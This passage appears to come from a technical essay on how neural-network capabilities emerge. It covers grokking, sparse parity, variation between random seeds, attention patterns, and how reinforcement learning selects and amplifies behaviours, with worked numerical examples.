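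The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia family, the average loss fell in proportion to size^−0.083 across six models, so a tenfold increase in size lowered it by about 17%. This calculation excludes a seventh, larger model that did not fit the curve. The loss on some individual tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes.

Michaud and colleagues explain this with a distinction borrowed from genetics. They call a prediction "monogenic" if it depends on one skill and "polygenic" if it depends on many. This is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to refute, since enough small jumps can approximate any smooth curve. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compared the theory's exponents with published results. The theory predicted well how the loss falls with network size, but usually predicted too slow a fall over training time.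 A "domino" model, in which a network learns its skills one after another, seemed to do better on training time, though the paper doesn't claim that it fully describes scaling either.

If something like this is right, it explains how OpenAI could publish a smooth loss curve even though nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear along it. The curve reflects how many skills a model has learned. To predict when a particular skill will appear, one would also need to know how often it is needed in the training data, and nobody has a list of the skills or their frequencies.

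### Progress behind a flat score

The quantization model assumes that individual skills arrive suddenly, but does not explain why. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied one such skill, sparse parity, in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. In one version, every input is a list of 50 values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of three of them. The network has to learn from examples which three matter.

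There are 50 × 49 × 48 ÷ 6 = 19,600 possible sets of three. Getting close doesn't help, because someone who picks two of the right values and one wrong one is correct exactly half the time. During training, accuracy typically stays near 50% for a long while and then rises sharply to 100%. This looks like a search that tries one set after another until it happens to find the right one.

Several results show that training is not a blind search. A blind search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, since its first guess is as likely to be right as any other, but none of a million training runs did. A blind search should also keep getting faster with more guesses in parallel, but widening the network stopped helping after a point. On small puzzles, the time to a solution grew as a power of the number of inputs, whereas the time for a blind search through the weights would have grown exponentially.

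Gradient descent instead follows a faint signal present from the first step. A version with five inputs, of which only the first two matter, is small enough to work out in full. It uses a single artificial neuron that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. All five weights start at 1, and the loss is minus the output times the correct answer. Of the 32 possible input combinations, 16 give a negative sum, and for these, small changes to the weights have no effect. For the other 16, the slope of the loss for each weight is minus the correct answer times that weight's input.

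The correct answer is x₁x₂. For the first weight, the answer times the input is x₁x₂x₁, which equals x₂ because x₁ squared is always 1. When the sum is positive, most inputs are +1, so x₂ tends to be +1, and its average over those 16 cases is 0.375. For the third weight, the answer times the input is x₁x₂x₃, which averages −0.125 over the same cases. Averaging over all 32 cases halves both figures and the minus sign reverses them, so the slope is −0.1875 for the two relevant weights and +0.0625 for the other three. A gradient step therefore raises the relevant weights and slightly lowers the rest, even though a single such neuron cannot compute the answer.

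With more inputs the difference gets smaller, and in a small batch of examples noise can easily hide it. But the difference keeps pushing the same weights in the same direction, while the noise tends to cancel over many steps. Barak and colleagues proved that ordinary networks with one hidden layer can learn this way, although the proof requires an even number of relevant inputs, a special choice of starting weights and very large batches. They rely on experiments for other settings, including those with three relevant inputs.

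They also proved why accuracy can stay flat for so long in an idealised network. It multiplies together three weighted sums, each over its own group of inputs, with one relevant input per group. On average, the gradient leaves the irrelevant weights alone, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If every weight starts at 1, the relevant weights grow at a rate equal to their own square, which gives 1/(1 − t) at time t. With 17 inputs per group, the accuracy works out at roughly:

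| Time | Each relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 53% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 98% |

By time 0.5 the relevant weights have doubled, but accuracy has barely moved. In real networks trained on sparse parity, Barak and colleagues found a similar build-up by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values. But two of the designs they tried improved steadily, with no plateau.

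### Grokking

A network can also have a flat test score because it has memorised its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. One operation was division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers from 0 to 96. In this arithmetic, a ÷ b is the number c for which b × c leaves a remainder of a when divided by 97. The network was trained on half of the possible equations, with each number represented by an arbitrary symbol.

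The network answered the training equations almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the half held out of training, it showed very little sign of learning until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to reach the same accuracy. Power and colleagues called this delayed success grokking.

The researchers chose the settings for that run to show how late generalisation could happen. With more training data, the scores on training and held-out examples tended to rise together. On another task, when the network saw between 25% and 30% of the table, each percentage point reduction in data made the typical time to generalise 40–50% longer. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other changes they tried. On some operations, the network never generalised within the training budget.

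In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how one such network did addition modulo 113, in which 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network had learned a circuit (a part that carries out an identifiable computation) that worked somewhat like a clock.

On a clock face, adding hours means adding angles, and going past 12 brings the hand back to the start. The network turns the two numbers being added, a and b, into angles x and y by multiplying each by 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It represents the angles by their sines and cosines and combines them using trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. For each possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is largest when c is correct.

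With only one frequency, the correct answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. The main network in the paper used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 55 + 71, the wrong answer 21 has a cosine of 0.998 at frequency 14, close to the correct answer's 1, but −0.99 at frequency 35. When the network adds the cosines across frequencies, they reinforce one another at the correct answer, 13, and tend to cancel elsewhere.

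Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it. They then looked back over training using two new measures based on these frequencies. Restricted loss is the loss with only those frequencies kept, so it falls as the circuit becomes useful. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

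In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training examples. From then until about pass 9,400, the loss on new sums stayed flat while the circuit steadily formed, according to the two measures. The loss on new sums then fell suddenly as weight decay removed the memorised answers, which required larger weights than the circuit did. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding. By those measures, most of the transition happened before the loss on new sums fell.

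Nanda and colleagues had to know the final circuit before they could define these measures, so they could not use them to predict when the test score would jump. Networks also do not all learn the same method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts that networks can solve modular addition with a "Clock" algorithm or a less familiar one called "Pizza", and says that researchers understand the finished algorithms much better than how training arrives at them.

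The delay depends heavily on the set-up. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argue in *Omnigrok* that it arises because training loss and test loss depend differently on the overall size of the weights. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, where it doesn't normally occur, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

### From toy tasks to language models

The explanations for a jump predict different measurements. If all-or-nothing scoring is responsible, a finer score on the same answers should start rising earlier. If the model acquired a single skill all at once, the loss should drop sharply on the examples that need it, even if the average loss barely changes. If progress is hidden, even the loss on those examples may stay flat while something inside the network changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends several similar checks before anyone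 claims emergence, including separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them.

Recent studies have found jumps that remain under finer scoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It describes a study by Kangaslahti and others (2026) that grouped training examples whose losses fell in similar ways. Some groups corresponded to concepts that the model had learned abruptly, with no visible jump in the average loss, as the quantization model would predict. The survey also cites evidence of hidden progress from Zucchet and others (2025), who found that the structures a model uses to recall facts formed during a plateau, after which its performance improved rapidly.

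Some of the new evidence is weaker. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports an abrupt change in the vocabulary of a model with 3.6 million weights, trained to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The loss curve did not show this change. But one of the paper's main measures was the number of correct words, and a single wrong letter makes a word incorrect, so all-or-nothing scoring could produce at least part of the jump.

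The toy experiments also differ greatly from language model training. Nanda's network was trained on the same roughly 3,800 sums thousands of times, with strong weight decay, and needed only one circuit. A language model typically sees most of its text once or a few times and has to learn an enormous number of things at once. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over directly to large-scale pretraining. Barak and colleagues also leave open how far ordinary language or programming tasks contain puzzles like sparse parity, in which partial knowledge does not improve predictions. The Pythia results suggest that clean, isolated jumps are the exception, at least for predicting single tokens.

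If hidden progress is common in large models, developers could in principle watch for a capability before it shows up in tests. But Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence so far that changes inside a network precede a new capability is retrospective. Researchers studied a finished mechanism, then looked for its beginnings in copies of the network saved earlier in training. To warn of a skill that no model yet has, they would need to recognise its mechanism without a finished example.

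## What changes when the same training run is repeated

When researchers repeat a training run with a different random seed, the average loss hardly changes, but one copy may have a particular skill that another lacks.

### Average loss and ordinary test scores

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports five training runs of a language model with 50 million weights. The standard deviation of the loss across runs, roughly the typical distance from the average, was 0.0027. Larger training steps or smaller batches made this standard deviation up to three times as large. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports results for a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on three separately drawn samples of text. Its loss was about 3, with a standard deviation between 0.0002 and 0.003 across the samples.

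A difference of 0.003 is 0.1% of the loss. At the rate that loss fell with size in the Pythia models, making the model about 1% larger would give the same improvement.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measures the effects of starting weights and data order separately, using a model with 300 million weights trained on very little text. The standard deviation across runs was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects added up as independent errors, changing both would give √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105. These are rough estimates from five runs each, but they suggest that one small disturbance is enough to make runs diverge, and that a second adds little to the variation.

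Accuracy on new examples of a familiar kind is also stable across runs. Two image networks may score differently on the same test partly because one happens to do better on those particular images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) corrects for this and estimates how accurate each network would be on an unlimited supply of similar images. For fully trained networks, the variance of this accuracy between runs was a twentieth of the variance in test scores. Networks trained for only four passes through the data differed more, by about half a percentage point.

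Language models show a similar pattern on broad tests. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights that differed only in their starting weights. On HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions on how a passage continues, the models averaged 70.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, they averaged 11.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, or about three problems.

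Differences of this size can still mislead someone comparing two designs. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that chance alone could move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4% in models with 1.3 billion weights, as much as many claimed improvements. But none of these differences looks large enough to mean that some runs learned a skill and others didn't. If one of Madaan's ten models had scored 20 points away from the other nine, the standard deviation would have been about 6.

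An average score can be stable across runs even when the skills learned vary. Suppose a test covers 100 independent skills, and each run has an even chance of learning each one. The share learned will have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across runs. With 10,000 skills, the standard deviation falls to half a point, although the chance of learning each skill is unchanged.

### Equal scores, different answers

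van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, which made ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Copies of the same size mostly had similar accuracy, but they agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5. If two copies would agree on a quarter of the questions by luck, a kappa of 0.5 means that they actually agree on 62.5%.

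Two of the fifty runs were clear outliers, both at the largest size. Their loss spiked during training and their task scores dropped sharply. Statistics of their weights became abnormal long before the scores fell, which might serve as a warning. But van der Wal and colleagues could predict final performance reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which use 84% of the compute. Ten runs at the largest size, two of them outliers, are also a small sample on which to base a prediction method.

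*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of copies of the same model trained with different random seeds. Early in training, all the copies learned how common each word is and became more alike. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, as they started to use context, they grew apart even though loss kept falling at every model size, so they were improving in different ways. Copies of the larger models then slowly grew more alike again, but copies of the smallest never did. The copies agreed best on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, they ended up further apart than they had been before training.

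Differences between the runs' answers matter more on unfamiliar data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on data like the training data. Test scores then give no reason to prefer one of these models, so arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which one training produces.

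In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on distorted ones.

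D'Amour and colleagues also found this in systems meant for real use. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the standard test. Their evidence from a model that identifies skin conditions is weaker. Accuracy on particular skin types varied between copies, but small samples could easily explain this for three of the four types they checked.

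### Runs that fall into two groups

Scores on unfamiliar data could vary smoothly between repeated runs, or they could separate into successes and failures. Distinguishing these two patterns takes far more than ten runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, at each of many sizes.

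In one task, the networks trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. To make this easier, they wrote the answer's digits in reverse order and had markers for lining up the digits. Zhao and colleagues used 200 seeds per size, and varied either the number of layers or the width of each layer. In the other task, the networks had to count from one number to another. They trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60, with 250 seeds per size.

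At many sizes, the scores were bimodal. Some networks had learned a method that worked on longer sums, others had not, and few were in between. As the networks got larger, the share scoring above 20% on addition mostly rose gradually, and so did the average score of those networks. But the most common score jumped when the successful group became the larger one.

Published scaling curves usually show one run per size. Zhao and colleagues drew such curves from their own runs, using the same seed at every size within a curve. With the same data and settings, some seeds gave a smooth curve and others a sudden gain. Each point on a curve is in effect a separate draw even though the seed is the same, because a larger network has more starting weights, and the random numbers the seed produces for it have no meaningful relation to those for a smaller one.

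Networks still had to reach a minimum size. Those with one layer never learned to count to the longer length, however wide they were, although they were almost perfect on the lengths they had trained on. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly when the networks reached three layers, or a width of two attention heads (units that move information between tokens). So the probability of success can itself jump when a skill first becomes learnable. But these jumps occurred at sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

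In one series of counting experiments, the average score fell as the networks got wider and then rose again. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving with width.

Zhao and colleagues first counted an answer as correct only if every token was right, which can exaggerate small differences. They therefore rescored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens. Average loss would have hidden many failures, because the correct tokens would have outweighed the rare errors. The runs still fell into two clear groups for addition, but the failed runs were more spread out for counting. All-or-nothing scoring can't be the only reason for the two groups, although a continuous measure can also exaggerate some differences more than others.

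### What one run per size would show

A gradual change in probability can produce a jump in scores. Suppose that successful runs score 80 and failed runs score 5, and that the success rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.9 across three model sizes.

| Model size | Success rate | Average over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 20 | 5 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 42.5 | 5 and 80 equally |
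| Large | 0.9 | 72.5 | 80 |

The small model's average score is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 5 = 20. The same calculation gives 42.5 and 72.5 for the other two sizes, so the averages rise fairly steadily. But every run scores either 5 or 80, so a developer who trains one model of each size will never see these averages.

The chance of getting 5, 5 and 80 is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. The chance of getting 5, 80 and 80 is the same, so 72% of the time the developer sees one clean jump. In another 15% of cases, a larger model does worse than a smaller one. In the remaining 13%, the models all succeed or all fail.

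One in five small models would learn the skill, but a developer who got scores of 5, 5 and 80 from a small, a medium and a large model might reasonably conclude that it needs the large one. Repeating the runs helps, but slowly. If the developer trained ten small models, there would still be about an 11% chance that all of them failed. The standard error of the estimated success rate for medium models would be 16 percentage points with ten runs and still 3.5 with 200.

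If a real skill behaves like this, a forecaster might be able to predict how likely a run is to succeed and how well successful runs will do. Even if both predictions were exactly right, the score of the next run would remain uncertain.

### Partly retrained language models

Fully training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, reset some of the weights in their last layers to random values, and continued training them. The training data were mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For the main comparisons, they trained 80 copies with different random values on each mixture.

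When 5% of the training data came from MMLU, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero on the exam. At 10%, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above. When MMLU made up more than 20% of the data, every copy scored around 25% or better. All 80 copies of the larger model reached that level with 10% MMLU data. With less MMLU data, copies of the larger model also split into two groups, although this finding comes from only 20 copies per mixture.

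Guessing gives 25% on a four-option exam, so a score near zero means the model was not giving valid answers. The two groups therefore differed mainly in whether a copy had learned to answer in the required format. Some copies in the higher group had also recovered part of the model's original knowledge, but the split is not evidence that chance decides whether a language model knows any law or chemistry.

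The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the exam, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001). But the distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 copies had one smooth peak, so it did not reveal the split. The copies shared almost all their pretrained weights, so the experiment is only a substitute for repeated pretraining.

Zhao and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on a grammar task, turning statements into questions. For "The dog will chase the cat that can swim", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same correct question as moving the main clause's auxiliary, because both are the same "will". For "The dog that can swim will bark", moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?"

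All the questions in the training data were compatible with both rules. The data also contained statements for the model to repeat, and 90% of these had a structure that favoured the correct rule. On sentences where the rules differ, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, as if they applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer models scored 100% with most seeds and 0% with some, so they applied one rule consistently, but chance still affected which one.

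### Learning where to look

These experiments show that some repeats of a training run can succeed while others fail, but not what the failed runs lack. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates this by testing the ten Pythia runs at each of the five sizes on simple skills, such as repeating a string or continuing a numbered list.

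Their proposed explanation involves attention, the mechanism that transformers use to move information between tokens. For each token, an attention head assigns that token and the earlier ones weights that add up to 1, then passes on information from them in those proportions. These weights make up the head's attention pattern. To repeat a string, for instance, a model has to find where the string appeared earlier and retrieve what came next.

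In the repetition test, a model saw the digits from 1 to 9, then from 1 to 8, and had to predict another 9. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten runs could do this by the end of training, but at smaller sizes some runs never could. The runs that succeeded learned the skill at very different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. A run succeeded once the correct token became the most likely one. In the plotted runs, the improvement was also abrupt when measured without this threshold, since the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

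Baherwani and colleagues then tried to give a model the skill before it had learned it. For a given run, they took the first saved copy that could do the task and the copy saved just before it. They gave both copies the same text, but forced one attention head in the earlier copy to use the same head's attention pattern from the later copy, leaving the earlier copy's other weights unchanged. They repeated this for each head and picked the 16 that most changed the probability of the right answer. When they replaced all 16 patterns at once, the earlier copy recovered most of the later copy's performance.

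The earlier copy could already do most of the remaining work and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. The skill needed several attention heads. In the repetition task, it needed both a head that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied. The experiment probably makes the effect look somewhat neater than it is, because Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads using the same example on which they measured the result.

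Most of these results also concern one example per task, and different examples of the same task became solvable at different times. Only seven of the ten largest models could solve every example in a wider set of repetition tests. In those seven, the sets of important heads for different examples overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This suggests that a model uses some of the same heads for different examples, but doesn't learn to copy in a single event.

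Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built a task that has one. In this linear-map task, a network reads 16 bits and outputs another 16. Each output bit depends on whether a fixed set of the input bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, so the network has to learn 16 different sparse-parity problems at once. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell in steps. In the step they examined closely, two attention heads had together found the right input bits for one output bit. Runs with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

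When each output depended on eight of the 16 inputs, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. Baherwani and colleagues then added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct inputs, and the network learned the task in under 1,000 steps. It still had to learn how to combine those inputs, so the bottleneck, at least for this task, was clearly finding the attention pattern.

Patterns involving about half of the inputs were the hardest to learn, perhaps partly because there are more of them. With 16 inputs, there are 16 ways to choose one, 560 ways to choose three and 12,870 ways to choose eight. Longer inputs also made learning harder. In a second task, the network needed only a few neighbouring positions, but with a long enough input it made no progress in 10,000 steps until it received the correct pattern.

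More attention heads helped in both tasks, although heads that were too small slowed learning in the second. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for a useful pattern separately, so more heads mean more chances to find one. If each head had a 10% chance of finding a pattern, the chance that at least one of H heads succeeds would be 1 − 0.9^H, which is 57% for eight heads and 97% for 32. Larger models would then succeed more often without any sharp threshold, much as in the addition experiments. This is only a sketch, since real heads train together and some skills need several of them.

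The training data also affect the odds of a lucky outcome. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues used four seeds and trained models on artificial sequences before ordinary text. The models tended to learn a simple repetition skill earlier, but the artificial data gave no consistent benefit for continuing patterns. Developers may therefore be able to improve these odds without knowing which seeds will be lucky.

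### Does chance fade in larger models?

Several of these results suggest that whether a model learns a particular skill depends less on chance as models grow. The larger Pythia models all passed the repetition test, and all 80 copies of the larger Qwen model learned the exam format from a mixture that taught it to only some copies of the smaller one. The larger Pythia models' predictions also became more alike late in training. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a similar trend in repeated reinforcement learning, where programming scores varied less between seeds at 32 billion weights than at 7 billion.

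But a larger model also starts to learn harder skills, and some of those may be as uncertain for it as repetition was for a small one. In the grammar task, moving from three layers to six created the split between runs that succeeded and runs that failed. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger, more accurate image model, all trained from the same pretrained weights. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.09 points on ordinary photographs but 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast. So as models grow, chance probably matters less for any one skill but may matter just as much for the skills that are new at each size.

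Settling this for the largest models would require repeating their training runs, which almost never happens. *SPICE* (2026), which studied much smaller models, still used only one seed per configuration because of the cost, and notes that other recent pretraining studies do the same. Madaan's ten models are large for this research, but training each one took only about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is less than half the compute used to train the 13-billion-weight GPT-3 model from 2020.

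Madaan and colleagues also trained one model with 13 billion weights for longer, and its MMLU score jumped after about 800 billion tokens. With only one run, they could not tell whether another seed would have produced the jump at 400 billion tokens, at 1,200 billion or not at all.

A developer can roughly estimate a benchmark's ordinary noise from a single training run instead of repeating the run. For *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion weights, half with different starting weights and half with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these models also tended to vary a lot between the last saved copies of a single run. But this method would probably miss a split of runs into two groups. In the made-up example, a failed run might stay close to 5 in every late copy, and a developer could not tell from those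 scores that half of all runs reach 80.

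## How reinforcement learning selects among behaviours

In pretraining, the text supplies the right next token, and the gradient shows which way to move each weight to make that token more likely. In reinforcement learning, there is usually no right answer to copy. Instead, the model makes its own attempts, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. This is variation and selection, applied to attempts instead of organisms.

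In reinforcement learning, gradient descent can only raise or lower the probability of attempts that the model has already made. A low score doesn't indicate what a better attempt would have looked like. But the attempts come from a pretrained model, so an attempt at a geometry problem already looks like geometry, and some attempts may be correct before any reinforcement learning.

### The arithmetic of selection

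Suppose a model checks its work in 10% of its attempts, and that those attempts earn 0.5 more reward on average than the rest. In a simplified picture of training, each step multiplies the odds of a behaviour by e^(step size × reward difference). With a step size of 1, the factor is about 1.65. The odds of checking start at 1 to 9, or 0.111, and rise to 0.183 after one step, so the model checks its work in 15.5% of attempts. After ten steps the odds are 16.5 and the rate is 94%.

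This rule has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating a belief, with the starting rate as the prior and e^reward in place of the evidence. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes the resemblance and uses the same two factors to predict which patterns of thinking a model will end up with: how likely a pattern was to begin with, and how far it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected.

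If the rule applied at every step, it would take a behaviour from one attempt in a million to more than half of all attempts in 28 steps. But training can only reward behaviours it has sampled. With 1,000 attempts per step, the behaviour would initially appear in about one step in a thousand, and the other steps would not reinforce it.

Very large training runs can produce some behaviours that are extremely rare. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection trained Beam, a language model with 501 billion weights. Its reinforcement learning generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. In a run of that size, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each attempt, whatever the task, would turn up about a hundred times. If it were relevant to only one task in ten thousand, it would probably not turn up at all.

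### Why rare behaviours spread slowly

A rare behaviour faces other difficulties besides being sampled. Reflection used the GRPO method, in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the attempt's advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt.

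If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens when a task is far too easy or far too hard.

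Borrowing from population genetics, Reflection's researchers derived an equation for how quickly a behaviour spreads under this method:

change in log-odds per batch ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and g is how far their rewards exceed those of the other attempts, in standard deviations. The learning constant, κη, has one value for the whole training recipe.

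If π = 10% and g = 1, the group's average reward is 0.1 above that of the attempts without the behaviour, so attempts with it have an average advantage of 0.9 and the rest have −0.1. The total push on each kind of attempt is its share of the attempts times its average advantage, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the behaviour and 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09 for the alternatives. The gap between them grows by 0.18 times the learning constant, as the equation predicts.

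The simple rule adds the same amount to a behaviour's log-odds at every step. In Reflection's equation, the amount shrinks as the behaviour gets rarer, because fewer attempts show the behaviour and can be reinforced. The table shows how long a behaviour would take to reach 50% under each rule, assuming 2κηg equals 0.5 and there is no sampling noise.

| Starting rate | Steps under the simple rule | Steps under Reflection's equation |
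|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 27 |
| 1% | 9 | 216 |
| 0.1% | 14 | about 2,000 |
| One in a million | 28 | about 2 million |

These figures depend on g staying fixed, which is a reasonable assumption for a trait that is one of many influences on the reward. If the behaviour alone decides whether an attempt succeeds, GRPO gives rare successes a larger advantage. One correct attempt among 16 has an advantage of 3.9 rather than 1.73, so the wait would be much shorter than in the table, though still longer for rarer behaviours.

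Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which modest differences in the starting rates of behaviours can become large differences in outcome. The state of a model just before reinforcement learning therefore matters a lot.

### Forecasting which behaviours will spread

Reflection's equation is useful because researchers can measure its inputs before training begins. The researchers scored a few dozen groups of attempts from the starting model to get π and g. They fitted the learning constant on one completed run and reused it for the others.

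Under a companion equation, the reward itself should rise at a rate equal to the learning constant times the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Progress therefore slows as attempts at the same task become more alike in quality, because training has less to select from. Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains in different parts of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. For comparison, Reflection used the starting model's best result over several attempts to predict the gains, and the correlation was 0.46. Based on the squared correlations, the two predictions account for about 62% and 21% of the variation.

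The behaviour equation also predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would spread or die out under different reward functions. Reflection used these predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed unneeded formatting and rigidly templated answers.

The method successfully predicts the results of a stage of training that looks from outside like trial and error, but it has limits. All 318 runs came from one company's training programme. A few dozen groups are also unlikely to reveal a very rare behaviour. Thirty groups of 16 make 480 attempts, which would have less than a 5% chance of including a behaviour with a rate of one in 10,000. The method forecasts only what will happen to behaviours that researchers have already thought to look for and can find in the starting model.

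Researchers at Reflection rewrote the reasoning examples used just before reinforcement learning to be more concise and less formulaic. The model trained on the rewritten examples scored no better at first on the company's test of conversational quality, but its score unexpectedly rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning. So two models with equal scores can differ a great deal in how much they gain from the next stage of training.

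### New abilities or more frequent ones

If reinforcement learning selects among attempts, it may only make existing capabilities more frequent rather than create new ones. That was clearly the case in one example from Beam. Reflection wanted the model to decline factual questions when it didn't know the answer, but the starting model rarely declined anything. The researchers therefore first trained it on examples, about two thirds abstentions and one third correct answers, to make declining common enough for reinforcement learning to select.

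The model received 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. If it has probability p of being right, answering scores p on average, which is better than abstaining only when p is above 0.5. If only correct answers had scored points, guessing would have been better than abstaining whenever the model had any chance of being right.

Before this training, when the model reasoned at length, it wrongly answered 41% of the test questions that it declined after brief reasoning. After the training, it wrongly answered 12% of them. Confident errors fell, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed roughly stable. Reflection concludes that the training changed when the model answers without changing what it knows.

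The effect of reinforcement learning on harder skills, such as solving mathematics problems, is more debatable. In 2025, researchers compared base models with versions trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with 256. The researchers took this to mean that training had concentrated the models on known ways of earning reward, and that the models had lost some solutions the base models could still find.

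A made-up example shows how both results can be true. A base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on a single attempt, so its single-attempt score is 2%. With 256 attempts at each problem, it solves 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%, of them. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving each of 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its single-attempt score rises to 63%, but it can't solve more than 70% of the problems with any number of attempts.

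The second model is far better for most users, who don't want to read 256 answers and wouldn't know which one to keep without a checker. But the comparison suggests that a jump in the single-attempt score can come from a model succeeding more often on problems it could already sometimes solve.

High values of k also make the base model look better than it is, since some of its correct answers may be lucky guesses. If the answer to a question is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including it. Critics have therefore proposed counting an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is also valid, which can reverse the conclusion.

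The same gain can also be fairly described as either a new capability or an amplified one. Suppose a problem needs five steps, and the base model gets each step right with probability 10%. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the probability for each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem 59% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but to anyone testing only whole problems, the capability would seem new.

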